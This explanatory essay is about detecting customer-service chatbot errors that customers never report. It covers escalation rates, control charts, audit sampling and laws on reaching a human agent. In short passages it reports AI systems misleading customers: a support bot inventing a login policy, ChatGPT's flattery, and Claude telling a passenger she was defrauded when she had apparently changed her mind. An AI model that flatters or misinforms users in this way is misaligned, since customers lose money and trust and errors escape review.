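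The two systems differed in far more than style, so the test can't show whether warmth makes customers less likely to escalate. It is still relevant to monitoring, because a manager who watched only requests for a person would have missed a fall of almost two thirds in the error rate, and might equally have missed a rise.

### Can reports alone reveal how much people leave out?

This problem also arises in other kinds of reporting. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) divide reports about harmful systems into true and false ones, much as the formula above does. They note that reports alone are not enough to estimate how often people report.

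Duplicate reports can sometimes help separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied how residents of New York and Chicago report problems such as fallen trees to their city. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the number of further reports before the city deals with it shows how readily people report that kind of problem.

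A company could use the same method for a faulty rule that affects many customers, such as the login policy that Cursor's support system invented. If six more customers complained in the three weeks between the first complaint and the correction, the rate would be two complaints a week. If that rate were steady, the average wait for a first complaint would be half a week, so the error probably began not long before the company heard of it.

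The method doesn't work for a mistake in a single customer's account, because nobody else can report it. It also doesn't work for a rule that no customer has questioned.

### Why a fall needs investigating

A control chart, which factories use to monitor defects, helps distinguish a real change in a rate from ordinary variation. It plots the rate over time between an upper and a lower limit. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a guide to statistical software, describes limits set at a chosen multiple of the standard error above and below the average. JMP's *Control Limits for P and NP Charts* (2021) gives three as the default.

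For a rate of 3% and 10,000 conversations a month, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000), or about 0.17 percentage points. Three standard errors are 0.51 points, so the limits are about 2.5% and 3.5%. The warm chatbot's rate of 2.04% is well below the lower limit, so the difference from 3% is almost certainly not due to chance.

A point below the lower limit can mean fewer errors, fewer reports of errors or a broken button for reaching an agent, yet companies tend to investigate rises in complaints and treat falls as a success. The company should check the button first, since that takes minutes, and then look for changes in the kinds of question customers asked. If neither explains the fall, it needs to count errors.

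A chart has blind spots of its own:

- **Small numbers.** With only 1,000 conversations a month, the limits widen to about 1.4% and 4.6%, and a fall to 2.04% would not stand out.
- **Slow changes.** If the rate drops by 0.1 points a month and the company compares each month with the last, it will never see an alarm. Against a fixed average of 3%, the rate would cross the lower limit in the sixth month.
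- **Changes that cancel out.** If the plain chatbot's errors doubled to 1,000 while the share that customers noticed halved to 25%, the rate would stay at exactly 3%, and 900 errors would go unreviewed.

Escalation rates also vary more than the formula assumes, because of holidays, price changes and delivery strikes. Limits based on the company's rates in past months would produce fewer false alarms.

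*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, collected for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some participants wanted companies to set a baseline for a system's performance and a "deviation threshold" that would trigger a review. A control chart provides both, as long as the company investigates escalation rates below the lower limit as seriously as those above the upper one. Participants also asked how to monitor design patterns such as sycophancy and anthropomorphism, which suggests that standard methods do not yet exist.

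### Random audits of quiet conversations

To count errors that customers don't report, the company can run random audits of the conversations that nobody escalated.

Suppose reviewers read 400 of the plain chatbot's unescalated conversations and find 16 errors, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true error rate, is roughly 2% to 6%. Across 9,700 unescalated conversations, that is about 200 to 580 unreported errors. If reviewers had found no errors in the 400 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

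Audits supply the value missing from the formula. An audited error rate of 4% implies about 390 unreported errors. Adding the 100 errors in the escalated cases gives 490, close to the true figure of 500, so about 20% of errors reached a person. The interval around that share is wide (15–34%), but the share could not be estimated from R alone.

The company could also contact the 16 affected customers, whom it ought to compensate anyway, and ask whether they noticed the mistake. In this example, about ten would not have noticed it, and six would have noticed but done nothing. Their answers are less reliable than the error count because the question may change what they remember.

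#### How many audits are enough?

Comparing two chatbots takes many more audits than estimating the error rate of one. Errors remain in 4.1% of the plain chatbot's unescalated conversations and 6.3% of the warm one's. The company needs to audit about 1,650 of these conversations from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 400 from each, the chance is 28%.

These figures rely on the normal approximation, a standard shortcut that NIST's *Sample sizes required* also uses for testing defect rates. Minitab's *2-Sample % Defective Test* reports simulations in which the approximation predicted the power of an exact test almost perfectly.

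The definition of an error matters even more than the sample size. Stoianov and colleagues found some kind of error in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions, but a critical error in only 0.7% of a separate sample of 722. T-Tech had set a 5% limit on critical errors as a condition for deploying the agent. Five assessors reviewed each item, and an error counted only if at least three chose the same category.

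The company continued these reviews after the launch. In the first 25 days, assessors recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.1%, a higher rate than in the test. This doesn't prove that the agent got worse, because the mix of customers may have changed, but the company would have missed the increase if it had stopped the reviews.

#### Using AI to read more conversations

AI can screen far more conversations than people can, but its errors affect the count. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank Nubank uses language models to grade its service agents. Nubank trusts these grades only on questions where human reviewers agree sufficiently with one another. Gupta and colleagues also warn that AI graders can favour longer answers, or answers from their own model.

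*CARE* (2026), which describes quality checks on customer-service agents in live use, counts a conversation as bad only after a review and a further check have confirmed it. Inconclusive conversations and those the screening missed don't count as failures, so the failure rate is a minimum. If the screening software were worse at spotting errors in friendly language, a friendlier style could lower this rate without reducing errors. Having people review a random sample of conversations, including ones the software passed, would show how much it misses.

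### A plain-style comparison group

Audits can show that errors have risen, but not whether the chatbot's style is responsible. To test that, the company could permanently keep a randomly chosen group of customers on a plain version of the same chatbot, a kind of trial that researchers have yet to run. Holidays and price changes would affect both groups alike, so they wouldn't explain a difference between them.

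The company should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version of the chatbot, as T-Tech did, so that returning customers get the same version. Otherwise a customer could get a wrong answer from the warm chatbot and complain to the plain one.

The size of the plain group depends on what the company wants to find out. If the group contains 10% of customers, the invented company gets 1,000 plain conversations and 9,000 warm ones a month. It would need almost three months for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between escalation rates of 3% and 2.04%. An even split would give it more than an 80% chance in one month. With the 10% group, comparing errors would take less than two months, but reviewers would have to read every unescalated plain conversation in that time to reach 1,650 audits.

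The comparison is informative only if the company looks at escalations and errors together. If the warm group escalates less and has no more unreported errors than the other group, customers probably like the chatbot better, and the company can keep the savings. If the warm group escalates less but has more unreported errors, the style may be causing harm. Fewer escalations and fewer errors would suggest that the warm version works better, perhaps because customers explain their problems to it more fully.

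Reviewers can't be fully blind in such a test, because the chatbot's style reveals which version they are reading. They may also be more forgiving of a wrong answer that comes with an apology. One solution is to give them a neutral summary of the case, such as "bought 24 November, asked for a refund 5 January, refused under the 30-day rule", and ask only whether the decision was correct.

### What other records add

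Tracking **repeat contacts** identifies some customers who leave a chat without an answer and try again later. At T-Tech, the share who returned within two days fell from 34.1% to 28.9% with the new agent, in line with the drop in errors. But the share who returned within five days fell only from 42.7% to 39.8%, so the two-day figures alone would have overstated the improvement.

**Abandonment** helps to measure a, the chance that a customer who asks for a person reaches one. If 300 customers ask and 240 get through, a is 0.8. To calculate this, the company has to log the request and the start of the human conversation as separate events. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a standard format for such logs in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*. They point out that current records may not show whether an AI system deliberately declined to decide or timed out.

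**Complaints made elsewhere**, such as to an ombudsman or on social media, can reveal errors that the company never thought to look for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recommend collecting people's reports about an AI system and looking for patterns. They warn that social media mostly reveals problems that make entertaining posts, as ChatGPT's flattery did in 2025. A wrongly refused return is unlikely to go viral. Outside complaints can also be slow; the tribunal decided Moffatt's case about 15 months after the chat.

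**Overturned decisions** show how often the chatbot was wrong in the cases customers disputed. In the invented example, 33% of the plain chatbot's escalations involve an error, compared with 41% of the warm one's. A rise like this while escalations fall is a reason for an audit. The share doesn't measure the chatbot's overall error rate, because it also rises when fewer customers escalate correct answers.

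Satisfaction ratings would have been misleading at T-Tech. The new agent made far fewer errors than the old chatbot, but its average rating was 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.45 for the old one. That difference could be due to chance, and only about one conversation in ten was rated.

#### Feedback buttons

Pressing a button to report a bad answer takes less effort than making a complaint, so more customers may do it. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), part of its AI policy, recommends a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer and a short form that asks what went wrong. It says whoever is responsible for the system should be able to promise that "a human will actually see it". FINOS's *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*, guidance for financial firms, suggests starting an incident response when a report is serious.

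Still, a customer who doesn't notice an error won't press a button. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe also expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

The playbook for NIST's AI risk framework therefore recommends examining the feedback system as well as the feedback. It advises organisations to measure how well error reporting works, how many people use it and how many know they can. It also suggests tracking the number, type and results of appeals. (The framework is under revision, and NIST's *Manage* says that a revised playbook will follow.) A company could apply this advice by asking a random sample of customers whether they knew how to reach a person. If few did, the company could conclude very little from a low escalation rate.

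### Different tasks and different customers

An overall escalation rate can hide large changes in opposite directions. For example, 8,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 monthly conversations might be about deliveries and 2,000 about refunds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery escalations | 160 of 8,000 (2%) | 220 of 8,000 (2.75%) |
| Refund escalations | 140 of 2,000 (7%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |
| All escalations | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 300 of 10,000 (3%) |

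The overall chart is flat, but on separate charts the escalation rate for deliveries has risen above its upper limit of about 2.5%, and the rate for refunds has fallen below its lower limit of about 5.3%. The fall in refund escalations deserves attention first, because a wrongly refused refund costs the customer money and is hard for her to detect.

The overall rate can also change even if the chatbot and customers' willingness to complain stay the same. If refund questions fell from 2,000 to 500 after the January returns season, and delivery questions rose by the same number, the overall rate would drop to 2.25% and set off an alarm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating how often harm could occur separately from how often it does. For this company, that means counting refund conversations before judging the number of refund complaints.

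More charts produce more false alarms. If a company checks 20 charts a month, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will cross a three-standard-error limit by luck. That is manageable, but a company that split its data into hundreds of groups would need wider limits.

#### Customers who complain less

Some groups report less than others even when they have the same problems. In Liu and colleagues' data, residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems with street trees at three times the rate of residents of Queens, after allowing for the type of problem. Reporting was more common in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more graduates.

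Dai, Gradu and colleagues show how to draw a cautious conclusion about how often a group experiences harm, even when groups differ in how readily they report it. Suppose customers who use the chatbot in a second language make up 10% of customers but 17.5% of complaints, or 1.75 times their share. If the company is confident that this group is at most 25% more likely than average to report a given amount of harm, the group must experience harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 / 1.25).

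Comparing escalation rates between groups finds those that complain a lot, but it can miss groups that are badly served and rarely complain. If the chatbot makes errors in 10% of one group's conversations and the group reports 10% of those errors, 1% of its conversations lead to an escalation about an error. If another group has errors in only 5% of its conversations but reports 30% of them, its rate is 1.5%, so it wrongly appears to get worse service. To avoid this mistake, the company has to audit enough conversations from each group.

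Test questions can help when a company doesn't know which group a customer belongs to. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how auditors can send a chatbot the same prompts in different wordings and compare the quality of the answers. A shop could ask about the same refund in several dialects without collecting any personal data. This would show whether some dialects get worse answers, but not whether some groups of customers are less willing to dispute the answers they get.

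### When the company rewards a low rate

A containment target gives managers a reason to reduce escalations by any means. If they moved the "speak to an agent" button to a page where a third of customers couldn't find it, the plain chatbot's escalation rate would fall from 3% to 2%. The containment rate would improve, but unreviewed errors would rise from 400 to about 433.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people have to meet a target for it. Participants in the NIST workshops named it as a major difficulty in monitoring AI. A friendly style may lead to the same result unintentionally, because a manager who chooses the wording that produces the fewest requests for a person may not realise that it also produces fewer reports of errors.

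Adding a satisfaction target helps with some of this. Gupta and colleagues describe a trade-off at Nubank between satisfaction and the share of problems that customers solve without a person. A company can raise satisfaction by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to employees, but this lowers that share. Targets for both make hiding the agent button less attractive. However, the boots customer would still count as a success on both measures, since she left satisfied and never spoke to an employee.

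Discouraging customers from complaining or asking for a person can lower the escalation rate, but it is harder to lower an audited error rate that way. T-Tech said it aimed to raise automation while keeping critical errors below 5% of reviewed conversations, and the reviewers did not know which system they were judging. Auditors' pay should also not depend on how many conversations the chatbot handles without a person.

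*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) tested the value of such checks in a simulation of a company that approves changes to an AI system because they raise a test score. At some point, the changes began to raise the score without helping users. Measuring the real results of a random 40% of approved changes revealed the problem in 96% of runs. A company that makes few changes has to check a larger share of them to learn anything.

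### Complaints written with AI

Customers now use AI to write complaints, which can raise the escalation rate for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's errors. In *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, Couch-Friedman (2026), a consumer advocate, describes letters that travellers have sent her. They often cite laws that don't exist, demand far too much money and set deadlines. In one case, a cruise passenger who regretted buying a $25,000 ring asked Anthropic's Claude about it. Claude told her that she was a victim of fraud and should dispute the card payment, but Couch-Friedman thought the passenger had simply changed her mind.

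Complaints like this add to f, the escalations without an error, and can hide a fall in reports of real errors. If AI led to 60 more unfounded complaints a month about the warm chatbot, total escalations would rise from 204 to 264, an escalation rate of 2.64%. The rate would be back inside the control limits, so nobody would investigate, even though customers would still be reporting only 12% of errors.

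AI could also make complaints more useful to the company. Someone who pastes the chatbot's refusal and the shop's returns policy into an AI assistant may learn that the refusal was wrong, which raises n. Help with writing may also encourage people to complain when they would otherwise have given up, which raises v. Couch-Friedman sees mainly cases that went badly, so her column can't show which effect is more common.

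Companies often ignore complaint letters that cite invented laws, according to Couch-Friedman, but some of these letters may also identify a real error. Staff should therefore record whether each complaint identifies a real error, however it is written. The company can then chart confirmed errors separately from all complaints.

### The cost and privacy of audits

Auditing can cost more than a friendly chatbot appears to save. If a human conversation costs $3.40, as in the earlier example, the warm chatbot's 96 fewer escalations save the invented company about $326 a month. If each audit takes as much work as a conversation, 400 audits cost $1,360, and the 3,300 needed to compare the two versions cost about $11,200.

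But the warm chatbot leaves 216 more errors unreviewed every month. If each costs a customer $50, customers lose $10,800 a month, about the same as the company's one-time cost for the full comparison. The audits don't look expensive when the company counts losses that customers don't complain about.

A shop can reduce the cost of auditing by reviewing some types of conversation more often than others. It might review one in ten refund conversations and one in 100 delivery conversations. It then has to count each refund error found as ten and each delivery error as 100, or refund errors will seem to make up a larger share of all errors than they do.

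*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the amount of auditing to keep unaudited errors below a set rate. The company has to decide whether to calculate that rate as a share of all conversations or of all errors. The plain chatbot's 400 unreviewed errors are 4% of its conversations but 80% of its errors. A limit on the share of conversations permits much less auditing, and a chatbot that rarely makes mistakes could meet it even if nobody caught any of them.

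Audits also require employees to read conversations that customers may have thought no person would see, including some about debts, illness or a death in the family. Using a random sample limits how many they read, since 400 audits cover 4% of the invented company's conversations. Nubank masks sensitive fields in its logs, restricts who can open the logs and limits how long it keeps them. T-Tech replaced names, contact details and other personal information with realistic substitutes before sending text to outside AI models.

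Reviewers still need the facts the decision depended on. To judge the boots refusal, they need the date the customer bought the boots, but not her name or address.

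## What do laws require about reaching a person?

A law can bring a chatbot's errors to a person's attention in several ways. An access duty requires a company to connect customers to a person when they ask. A disclosure duty requires it to tell customers they are talking to a machine. A monitoring duty requires it to look for errors even when nobody has complained. California has just enacted access and disclosure duties, New York City has proposed some, and the European Union has both in several laws. Monitoring duties are much rarer and mostly apply to other uses of AI.

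### California's 15-minute rule

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that it applies from 1 January 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California. It defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in natural language. The shop that refused the boots refund would be covered only if it belonged to a company that large.

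A covered company must let customers ask for an agent during business hours on every platform where it provides customer service, including the telephone. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. Someone who disputes a charge at 4 p.m. on a Friday may have to wait until Monday afternoon. Once the customer is connected, the company must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute rule does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail.

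The company can comply without a visible "speak to an agent" button if customers can use "commonly understood" commands, menu choices or spoken requests, such as typing "agent". The text does not require the chatbot to mention these options. That could matter a lot, since customers of the telecom chatbot Lisa asked for an employee more often when the welcome message mentioned one. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *HB3653*, would go further by requiring businesses to offer customers a person at the beginning of a call or text chat.

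An earlier version of AB 1609 would have required a company whose chatbot answered the phone to try to provide a person within 15 minutes of the call, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final text, the 15 minutes start only when the customer asks for a person.

Businesses had objected to the time limits. *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticised the five-minute limit in a still earlier version as too rigid. In June, a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), called the limits arbitrary. It also wanted businesses to be allowed to offer human support by chat or email instead of by phone, and to have AI assistants try to solve a problem first. The final law keeps the 15-minute limit but lets companies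 offer appointments instead, and companies that had no telephone service on 1 January 2027 don't have to start one.

#### What a humanlike chatbot may still do

A covered company may not represent its chatbot as human. It must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. California already banned bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something. The new law extends this protection to service conversations, such as disputes over refunds.

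The law does not ban names, smiling avatars or sympathetic phrases. A more humanlike style makes it more likely that the company has to disclose that the customer is talking to a chatbot, but the chatbot can keep that style once the company has done so.

#### Enforcement and exceptions

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. How much they deter companies depends on how courts count violations, which the law doesn't specify. If a company ignored 1,000 requests for a person and each counted separately, it could owe almost $10 million. If they all counted as one initial violation, it would owe at most $5,000, about five minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company also satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable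 standards designed to achieve compliance.

The law excuses failures caused by emergencies and other unforeseen events. It exempts hospital communications, credit reporting agencies, and telecom and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. The telecom exemption matters here because much of the field evidence on complaints about automated service comes from phone companies.

A customer who is promptly connected to a person may still not get a human review. The law defines the agent as a person who provides customer service, but does not require the agent to read the chat or have the power to overturn its result.

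### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps giving customers the same useless answers. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would apply to companies of any size doing business in the city if technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that.

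The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and doesn't appear to have adopted a final rule within two weeks of it. Companies would also get a transition period. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), enforcement could be vigorous if the rule takes effect, because the department has gained funding and staff under Commissioner Samuel Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission.

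New York City's proposed rules would require businesses to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person. The requirement would also cover old-fashioned phone menus, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. California's disclosure rule covers only AI chatbots, and only when customers might be misled.

The rule is somewhat weaker than a requirement to let customers talk to a person, which is how Sundaram describes it, according to the commentator Brinsa (2026) in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. The city presumes that a business with no route to a person is breaking the rule, but the business can try to rebut that presumption. An acceptable route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably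 long, the business can instead offer one of seven alternatives, such as a contact form, a phone number or a promised callback. One person who commented on the proposal had shouted at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes and would have been satisfied with a voicemail inbox.

The mayor's administration calls the proposal the first of its kind in the country, and Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, says it "could be", although California had signed its access law three weeks earlier. The city's rule would go further than California's in one respect, by directly addressing wrong answers. According to Brinsa, a business would be committing a deceptive trade practice if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably gave customers irrelevant or erroneous information.

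A chatbot that refused every valid return from November might meet that description, though a single wrong refusal probably wouldn't. The city would first have to find out about the refusals, and the customers best placed to report them are those who had already noticed the mistake.

Supporters include the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, which says in *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) that the city cited its research. Published objections from business are harder to find. The US Chamber of Commerce submitted testimony to the City Council in October about a separate set of AI bills. In that testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argues that broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could cover routine customer-service tools, and that the city should settle its standards before enforcing them. A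 company could raise similar complaints about "substantially all" or "unreasonably" in the department's rule, but the testimony is not evidence that the Chamber opposes that rule.

### Contact and human intervention in the European Union

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires online traders to give consumers ways to contact them quickly and communicate efficiently. In a 2019 case before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, a German federation of consumer organisations argued that Amazon had not made its phone number clear enough to customers, although they could request a callback or use an online chat. The Court held that the directive did not oblige every trader to provide a phone number, and that other means could be enough if they allowed direct and effective communication.

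The EU later amended the directive, and since May 2022 traders have had to give a phone number and an email address. The directive still requires quick and efficient contact, but the 2019 case did not decide whether a chat with software can meet that standard. A chatbot that answers most questions correctly arguably does, but one that repeats a wrong answer and offers no way to reach a person could hardly be called efficient.

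Two other EU laws are more explicit. The Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, including marketplaces and social networks, to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. From June 2026, rules on financial services sold at a distance let consumers using a chatbot or similar tool obtain human intervention before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards.

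#### Decisions made only by software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

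Most service chats fall outside this right. A chatbot that gives opening hours isn't deciding anything about the customer, and refusing a refund for one pair of boots may not affect the customer significantly enough. The right much more clearly covers an automatic refusal of a loan. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that even producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By similar reasoning, the right might still apply when an employee approves whatever the chatbot recommends.

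Where the right applies, it entitles a person to more than a connection to an agent. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in the decision. An explanation that mentioned the 30-day limit and the date of purchase might show that a refusal was wrong, but the customer would have to ask for it.

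#### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The disclosure must come no later than the first interaction, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. As in California, the company can keep the chatbot's name and friendly manner.

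Disclosure helps customers most when they would otherwise think an employee had considered their case, such as those emailed by "Sam" at Cursor. It does little for customers who know they are talking to a chatbot and believe its answer. Its effect on requests for a person is also uncertain, because the freight trial tested disclosure on unsolicited offers of work, not on disputes.

### Spain's customer-service law

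Spain passed a broader law on customer service, Law 10/2025, in December 2025, and companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. It covers large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy, transport, telecoms and banking. They may not offer only automated contact. When customers phone and ask for a person, companies must answer 95% of those requests within three minutes on average, a far tighter standard than California's.

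Besides regulating access to a person, Spain's law requires companies to measure the quality of their customer service and have outsiders audit how they measure it. But the measurements mainly cover service levels, such as waiting times and complaint handling. A company could connect every caller in two minutes and still have a chatbot that misstates the returns policy to people who never call.

### How many errors can a right to a person reach?

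A law that connects everyone who asks for a person can still leave most errors unreviewed. In the invented example from the discussion of escalation rates, the company's plain chatbot made 500 errors a month. Customers noticed 250 of them and asked for a person in about 100 cases. If only 60% of these requests had been getting through, 440 errors would have gone unreviewed. The law would reduce that number to 400.

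The law might also encourage more customers to ask for a person, because they would expect an answer. But even if everyone who noticed an error asked for a person and reached one, 250 errors would remain. With the warm chatbot, 420 would remain, because customers noticed only 40% of its 700 errors. Better access can't reduce these numbers further, because customers who don't notice an error have no reason to ask for a person.

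The cases already described differ in the same way. The table shows what each duty might have achieved if it had applied at the time.

| Case | A person on request | Disclosure | Review of a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal of the boots refund | Nothing, because she didn't know there was an error | Nothing, because she knew Sam was a chatbot | Could find the error by checking the returns policy |
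| Air Canada's bereavement fare | Little, because Moffatt spoke to a representative the same day without exposing the error | Probably nothing | Could find the error by checking the page the chatbot linked to |
| Cursor's invented login policy | Could have led an employee to correct it | Would have shown customers that the reply came from AI | Could find the policy that didn't exist |

If the shop reviewed a random 4% of its conversations, it would probably miss the boots customer's chat. But if the chatbot had wrongly refused 100 customers for the same reason, the sample would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of their chats. The shop could then search its records for the other customers and refund them all, including those who had never suspected a mistake.

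Access laws can also raise the escalation rate without any change in the chatbot. If 60% of requests for a person got through before the law and all of them did afterwards, the invented company's recorded escalations would rise from 180 to 300 a month. Companies covered by AB 1609 should therefore be careful about comparing their January 2027 figures with December's.

### Does any law require companies to look for the errors?

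None of these laws specifically requires a company to audit service conversations that nobody escalated, or to publish how often customers ask its chatbot for a person. AB 1609 does not require audits, record-keeping or reports. Its signed text also does not give the attorney general power to write regulations, although GovBuddy's summary mentions such a power. California would therefore probably need another law to require monitoring.

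The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must collect and analyse data on how these systems perform in use, and the systems must keep logs automatically. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about parcels and returns is not. For automated decisions under the GDPR, the data protection authorities recommend regular quality checks, which could include decisions that nobody has contested.

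Britain's rules for financial firms come closest to a general duty. Firms must report how many complaints they receive and analyse the causes, and the regulator publishes figures for firms that receive many. These figures count formal complaints, not requests for an agent in a chat. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, firms must also regularly monitor the outcomes their retail customers get, including from customer support. A bank that looked only at complaints would struggle to show that it knew what happened to customers who didn't complain. Firms can choose how to monitor outcomes, and the duty doesn't require them to review a random sample of chats.

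The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms above a certain size to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of the software they use to moderate content. They must also report how many complaints they received about their moderation decisions and how many of those decisions they reversed. A marketplace may therefore have to publish an estimate of how often its software wrongly removes a post, but not how often its chatbot wrongly refuses a refund.
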